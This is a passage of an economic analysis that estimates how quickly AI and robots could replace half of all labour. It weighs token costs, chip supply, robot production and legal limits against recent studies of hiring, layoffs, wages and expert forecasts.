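At 700 million tokens, even the more expensive model costs $42,000 a year, less than half the $100,000 earned by a software engineer on $50 an hour. But remote workers worldwide earn an average of only about $20,000 a year (Erdil's $20 trillion divided among a billion people), so that model would be too expensive to replace most of them. Kimi would be cheap enough, though neither model can yet do most of these jobs.

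Low prices would help employers more than AI companies. At $8,400, Kimi would cost about eight cents for each dollar of the engineer's pay. That is not far above six cents, the price at which AI companies would barely earn the return Cahn thinks investors need, even if AI replaced half of all labour.

The number of digital workers the world's chips could run at the end of 2026 depends on several more assumptions.

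1. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips could have produced 6 billion output tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, by Epoch's estimate. They made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so all chips together could have produced about 15 billion.
2. Epoch estimates that this capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, which takes it to 51 billion.
3. Half the chips run models and the rest do research and training, as at OpenAI in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This leaves about 26 billion.
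4. Half of the remaining capacity stands idle outside busy periods, as 01.me assumes. This leaves 13 billion.
5. A model good enough to replace employees needs five times as much computing per token as Kimi. OpenAI charges ten times as much for its newest large model, and Epoch guesses that about half of what OpenAI charges is profit margin. This leaves 2.6 billion.

An output of 2.6 billion tokens a second would be enough for about 115 million digital workers, each using 700 million tokens a year. But an employee's work often depends on a lot of background. If the model had to keep about 128,000 tokens in context instead of 25,000, the chips could produce only a twelfth as many tokens, enough for about 10 million workers. The table shows how long it would take to reach a billion workers. A shortage of chipmaking machines might limit growth to the slower rate.

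| | 25,000 tokens in view | 128,000 tokens in view |
|---|---|---|
| Digital workers at the end of 2026 | 115 million | 10 million |
| Time to reach a billion at 3.4-fold growth a year | 1.8 years | 3.8 years |
| Time to reach a billion at 56% growth a year | 4.9 years | 10 years |

A shortage of chips could therefore delay the automation of remote work by several years. More efficient models would shorten the delay, and employers would use scarce capacity for the best-paid work first. But AI systems doing remote work would compete for chips with every other use of AI, and Epoch thinks demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply.

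Other estimates show how uncertain such figures are. Epoch estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI's chips alone could run about 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, as Erdil does, would have given about 100,000. 01.me put the world total at 6.8 million in early 2026, but one of its methods counts the AI workers that the industry's revenue would pay for, which is far fewer than the chips could run if they did nothing else.

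### Robots

If AI replaced all remote work and nothing else, the wages for that work would be $3.5–8.5 trillion short of half the world's total. Replacing the computer work in other jobs might close the gap. If it didn't, robots would have to do some of the remaining work.

Jones and Tonetti note that robots in car plants already do spot-welding and spray-painting that people used to do. Those jobs repeat the same movements in the same place. Most physical work is less predictable, and 80,000 Hours describes robotics as advancing rapidly but still lagging behind. A robot would also have to be very reliable to work alone. One that tried to pick up a car part every 30 seconds and succeeded 96% of the time would fail about five times an hour, so someone would have to stay nearby.

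Jones gives driverless cars as an example of how long machines can take to master less predictable work. Driverless cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in 2005, and more than 20 years later they are still spreading gradually.

Factories would also need time to build enough robots. If each robot worked two shifts and replaced workers who each earn $40,000 a year, filling the gap would take about 44–106 million robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, mostly arms fixed in place. If factories made that many general-purpose robots in 2027 and doubled production every year, they would reach the required total in six to eight years. If production grew by 50% a year, it would take nine to eleven. Doubling every year would require factories to build about 35 million robots in the seventh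 year, more than a third of the number of motor vehicles the world now makes annually. So even if Amodei is right that capable robots will arrive only a year or two after AI can do office work, replacing that much physical labour would take considerably longer.

The price of each robot might be less of a problem. A robot that cost $50,000, lasted five years and did the work of two people would cost $5,000 a year for each worker it replaced, before repairs, electricity and computing. But buying all the robots would cost $2.2–5.3 trillion, and manufacturers would have to raise money for new factories while AI companies were still trying to finance data centres.

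### Law, customers and reorganisation

An employer remains responsible for serious mistakes, whether a person or an AI makes them. Suppose an AI saves a company $60,000 a year compared with an employee, but makes one extra $1 million mistake every ten years. Those mistakes cost $100,000 a year on average, so the company is better off with the employee. By the definition used here, such work is not yet technically replaceable. Insurance could spread the cost but would not remove it, and insurers would want evidence of how often the AI fails before setting a price.

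Licensing can keep people in work that AI does well. Doctors, lawyers and electricians, for example, need a licence to practise. If only people could legally do the work that earns a quarter of all wages, AI would have to replace two thirds of the rest to reach half of the total. If customers also insisted on people for work that earned another tenth of all wages, AI would have to replace 77% of what remained. But the law may require only that a licensed person approves the work. If one doctor could safely approve what five doctors used to do, AI could replace much of their labour without any change in the law.

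Customers sometimes want a person even when a machine could do the job. Jones suggests people may choose to value art, music and sport because other people are involved. He and Tonetti list other work they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades, including running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and helping someone with dementia through a confused night. In some of these cases, prices may change customers' minds. Someone who would prefer a human tutor at $50 an hour might still choose an AI tutor at $1. Preferences will protect jobs best where customers are paying for human contact.

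Even where the law permits replacement and customers accept it, employers need time to reorganise. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Suppose AI became able to do all remote work, employers switched at a steady pace over ten years, and AI companies earned 20 cents for each dollar of wages they replaced. Revenue from replacement would take four and a half years to reach $1.8 trillion. If employers took 50 years to switch, reaching that revenue would take more than 22 years.

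Companies can adopt new software much faster than that. In *How agents are transforming work*, OpenAI reports that its agent Codex accounted for less than 10% of its average employee's tokens until August 2025. Every department, including Legal and Recruiting, later made Codex its main AI tool. OpenAI is an unusually favourable case because it makes the software and its staff know it well. Its lawyers and recruiters also changed only their tools, which takes much less reorganisation than handing their jobs to AI.

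## What has happened to jobs so far and what forecasters expect

Employers have begun to hire fewer people for some work that AI can do, but the effects so far are tiny compared with replacing half of all labour. Nearly all the good data are American, and they show much clearer signs of slower junior hiring than of mass layoffs.

### AI agents and job advertisements

The broadest study of AI agents and hiring is *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, which appeared in November 2026. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues combined 34.8 million American job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies with OpenRouter's records of AI agent use. Nobody publishes how much each company uses agents, so they inferred each company's exposure from its share price. They estimated how closely its weekly share returns followed growth in agent use over 26 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole market.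 Companies counted as highly exposed if their shares tended to do well in weeks when agent use jumped.

Borri and colleagues' clearest test uses Anthropic's release of a much improved coding agent, Claude Code 2.0, in September 2025. Agents accounted for under 9% of the tokens on OpenRouter that month and 77% a year later. The test uses each company's exposure from just before the release. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, growth in a company's job advertisements was 4.7% lower over the next six months. The average company posted about 334 advertisements a month, so this means about 16 fewer. Exposure had no significant relationship with advertising before the release, which makes it less likely that exposed companies were already cutting back.

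The fall was in junior and mid-level work, where job advertisements grew 4.5% less. The estimate for senior jobs was not statistically significant. Advertisements that asked applicants to use AI tools hardly changed, and advertised wages did not fall.

The study compares companies with each other, so it can't show how many jobs the economy lost. If exposed companies advertised fewer jobs and other companies advertised more, the total might not change. Share prices are also an indirect measure of exposure. More exposed companies later mention AI agents more often in their official filings, but one standard deviation more exposure raises the chance of a mention by only 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 5.5%. The usual measures of how much of an occupation's work AI could do were also little help in predicting which companies would advertise fewer jobs, which is odd because they should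 have been useful if agents were replacing people task by task.

### Young workers

The best-known research on young workers uses the same kind of occupational measure. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen summarise payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026 from ADP, a company that processes pay for many American employers. They find no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. That gap had been 15% in July 2025. An earlier version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), gave 16%, but that figure allowed for changes at each employer and is not directly comparable.

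Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Together, these changes produce the 19% gap (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), so about half of it comes from growth in the other occupations.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they had. The declines were greatest where people use AI to automate tasks, and where the work depends on knowledge people can learn from textbooks. Employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that depend more on knowledge gained through practice, which fits what Borri and colleagues found about senior jobs.

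Critics suspect other causes, especially the rise in interest rates, which made companies more cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains when technology companies are left out. But they accept that the gap shrinks once they allow for education, that part of the divergence began before AI was in wide use, and that their payroll sample contains larger gaps than national surveys do. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

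Another study found an effect on pay instead of jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, used records of what people do with Claude to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that in the occupations that used Claude most, real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023 and employment did not detectably change. They looked at whole occupations, so a rise in the number of older workers could hide a fall in the number of younger ones. The Stanford group found little change in base pay, and that disagreement is harder to explain. Edlich and Slok put the lost income at $28 billion a year, about 0.2% of American wages.

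### Missing jobs, layoffs and freelance work

The largest estimate of lost work comes from comparing employment with its past trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the group RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. By the report's definition, the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. According to the report, the cause is a lack of hiring, not layoffs, though higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

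The size of the gap depends heavily on which jobs are counted and how the trend is drawn. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Burning Glass's chief economist, Levanon, finds twice as many missing jobs in the information, finance, and professional and business services sectors. Levanon argues that if the cause were temporary, the gap would narrow as conditions settled, whereas it is widening. But a gap measured against a rising trend widens whenever growth slows permanently, whether because of AI or something else, such as slower growth in the number of workers.

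Layoffs are easier to count, but the counts miss most of what the hiring studies found. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. The count leaves out hiring freezes and people who left and were not replaced. It may also include people whom AI has not replaced, since a company that dismisses staff to pay for chips might call that an AI layoff. Andy Challenger, whose firm keeps a similar count, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI whether or not AI was taking over the jobs.

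Challenger's monthly count of announced job cuts attributed to AI fell from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. Models improved throughout those months, so the announcements are a poor guide to what AI can do. Goldman estimated from its modelling that the net loss was about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

Slower hiring mainly hurts the young, but *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that among workers who lose their jobs, those aged 35 and over fare worst.

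Clients can easily switch from freelancers to AI, so demand for freelancers should react early. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes research by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA on 49,610 freelancers who completed about 2.26 million contracts on Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%. Freelancers' education, work history and client ratings became 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while their hourly rate became more useful. Skilled freelancers may therefore lose their higher rates before demand for their work falls.

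A 7% fall is small for a market where switching is so easy, but the data end in March 2026, before most of the recent progress on the Remote Labor Index.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report produced with Upwork, emphasises that demand is shifting between kinds of freelance work. Clients are asking for new combinations of skills, and AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies would like this to be true, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money from freelancers. But such a shift is consistent with the fall in exposed categories, because a client may stop paying for translation and start paying someone to set up an AI translation system.

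### Why unemployment is still low

The official American unemployment rate, 4.0% in November 2026, includes only people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who wanted a marketing job but works in a restaurant counts as employed, and one who stays at university without looking for work is not in the labour force. Slower hiring can therefore damage careers without raising unemployment much. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so even if each of the 1.5 million missing jobs had left someone unemployed, that would account for only 0.9 percentage points of the 4.0%.

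Irwin and Brown report that the economy added 4.4 million jobs outside white-collar work while white-collar employment was falling. AI has also created demand for builders and electricians. Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would if it had followed the wider construction trend since 2022. That is more than all the layoffs attributed to AI, although, as Lichtenberg points out, the two numbers are not directly comparable, and the construction work ends when the buildings are finished. If funding for data centres ran out, these jobs would go too, and unemployment could rise even if AI had replaced no one else.

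Only 25% of American workplaces used AI in any part of their business, according to Census Bureau figures that Goldman cites, and a workplace can count as a user even if AI does very little of its work. In August, Goldman described the effects on hiring as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October, Goldman was warning in a memo that the effects had spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

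The labour market may also be weakening for reasons other than AI. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. If high interest rates explain much of this weakness, AI has replaced even less work than the number of missing jobs suggests.

### Productivity

If companies are producing as much as before with fewer people, output per worker should be rising. Levanon finds this in the sectors with missing jobs, where output kept growing while employment stalled. Furman doubts that AI has yet brought a large gain for the economy as a whole. In November 2026 he estimated that spending on data centres, leaving aside any gains from using AI, had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The figure is low because most of the money went on imports, and it rises to about 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included.

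Furman's assessment is compatible with AI having replaced some workers. If AI accounted for all 1.5 million missing jobs and output was no lower as a result, output per worker would be about 1% higher than otherwise. A gain that small, spread over three or four years, would be very hard to separate from everything else that affects productivity, whereas the effect of replacing half of all labour would be obvious.

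### How far this is from half of all labour

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers 148 million American jobs. The table puts the main estimates on that scale.

| Estimate | Jobs | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs attributed to AI, May 2023 to October 2026 | 208,000 | 0.14% |
| Goldman's net effect, one year at June's pace | 132,000 | 0.09% |
| Missing white-collar jobs, from all causes | 1.5 million | 1.0% |
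| Levanon's estimate, from all causes | About 3 million | 2.0% |
| Half of all jobs | 74 million | 50% |

White-collar jobs pay better than average. If the 1.5 million missing ones would have paid twice the average wage, they would account for about 2% of US wages. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be only a twenty-fifth of the way to replacing half of US labour, measured by wages.

The effect would have to double 4.6 times to grow from 2% to 50% of all wages. If it doubled every year, it would get there in mid-2031, but so far no employment measure has grown that fast for long. The gap for young workers grew from 15% to 19% in 11 months. At that rate, each doubling would take nearly three years, and 4.6 doublings would take until about 2039.

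### What AI researchers expected

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks some of them when AI could do every task and others when it could do every occupation. The table shows the year by which each set of combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
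| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The difference is likely due in part to the fact that researchers who were asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs before giving a date, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons will probably give a later date than someone who has thought about tasks in general. Neither date deserves much confidence, since a change in wording alone can shift the forecast by 69 years.

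The change between surveys is more informative. In one year, which included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey predates reasoning models and useful coding agents, so it is now mainly useful for showing how much the field underestimated the pace of progress.

### Expert panels and forecasting sites

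The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a regular panel of AI researchers, economists and other experts in 2025, and asked early on what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert expected 18%, up from about 4% in late 2024. Assisted hours are still paid human work, so this forecast falls very far short of AI replacing most labour by 2030, although the panel made it before the agents of 2026 arrived.

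On Metaculus, a site where anyone can forecast, people predict when a single AI system will pass four tests. The system has to seem human in a two-hour conversation with experts, assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in many subjects, and solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews. None of the tests requires an employer to use the system. Assembling the car takes a capable robot, which automating office work does not, but the other tests are much easier than doing a job for a year.

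In 2025, while the Metaculus date was moving later, the AI Futures Project also pushed its own dates back by one to two years. According to 80,000 Hours, it did so after allowing for research getting harder as the easiest improvements are used up. Coding agents then brought forecasts forward again in early 2026. These forecasts react strongly to the latest models, so the current dates could easily move again. Like Todd's odds and the AI Futures Project's model, they concern what AI will be able to do, not whether it will replace workers.

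### Forecasts about jobs themselves

Fewer forecasts estimate how many workers will actually be replaced. The consultancy McKinsey estimates in *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to find new kinds of work over the next decade, with a range of six million to 16 million. That is 7% of today's jobs, or 11% at the top of the range. The total includes people affected by trends other than AI, and McKinsey thinks the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. The estimate assumes gradual adoption, so it would be far too low if AI could soon do all remote work.

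In May 2025, Amodei made a much bolder forecast: AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. The Stanford figures for young workers are the nearest check, although they cover only some entry-level jobs and the gap they show may have causes other than AI. If that gap kept widening by four percentage points every 11 months, it would be about 36% in May 2030, when Amodei's five years end. For his forecast to come true, hiring would have to fall considerably faster than it has so far, and many people would have to lose jobs they already have.
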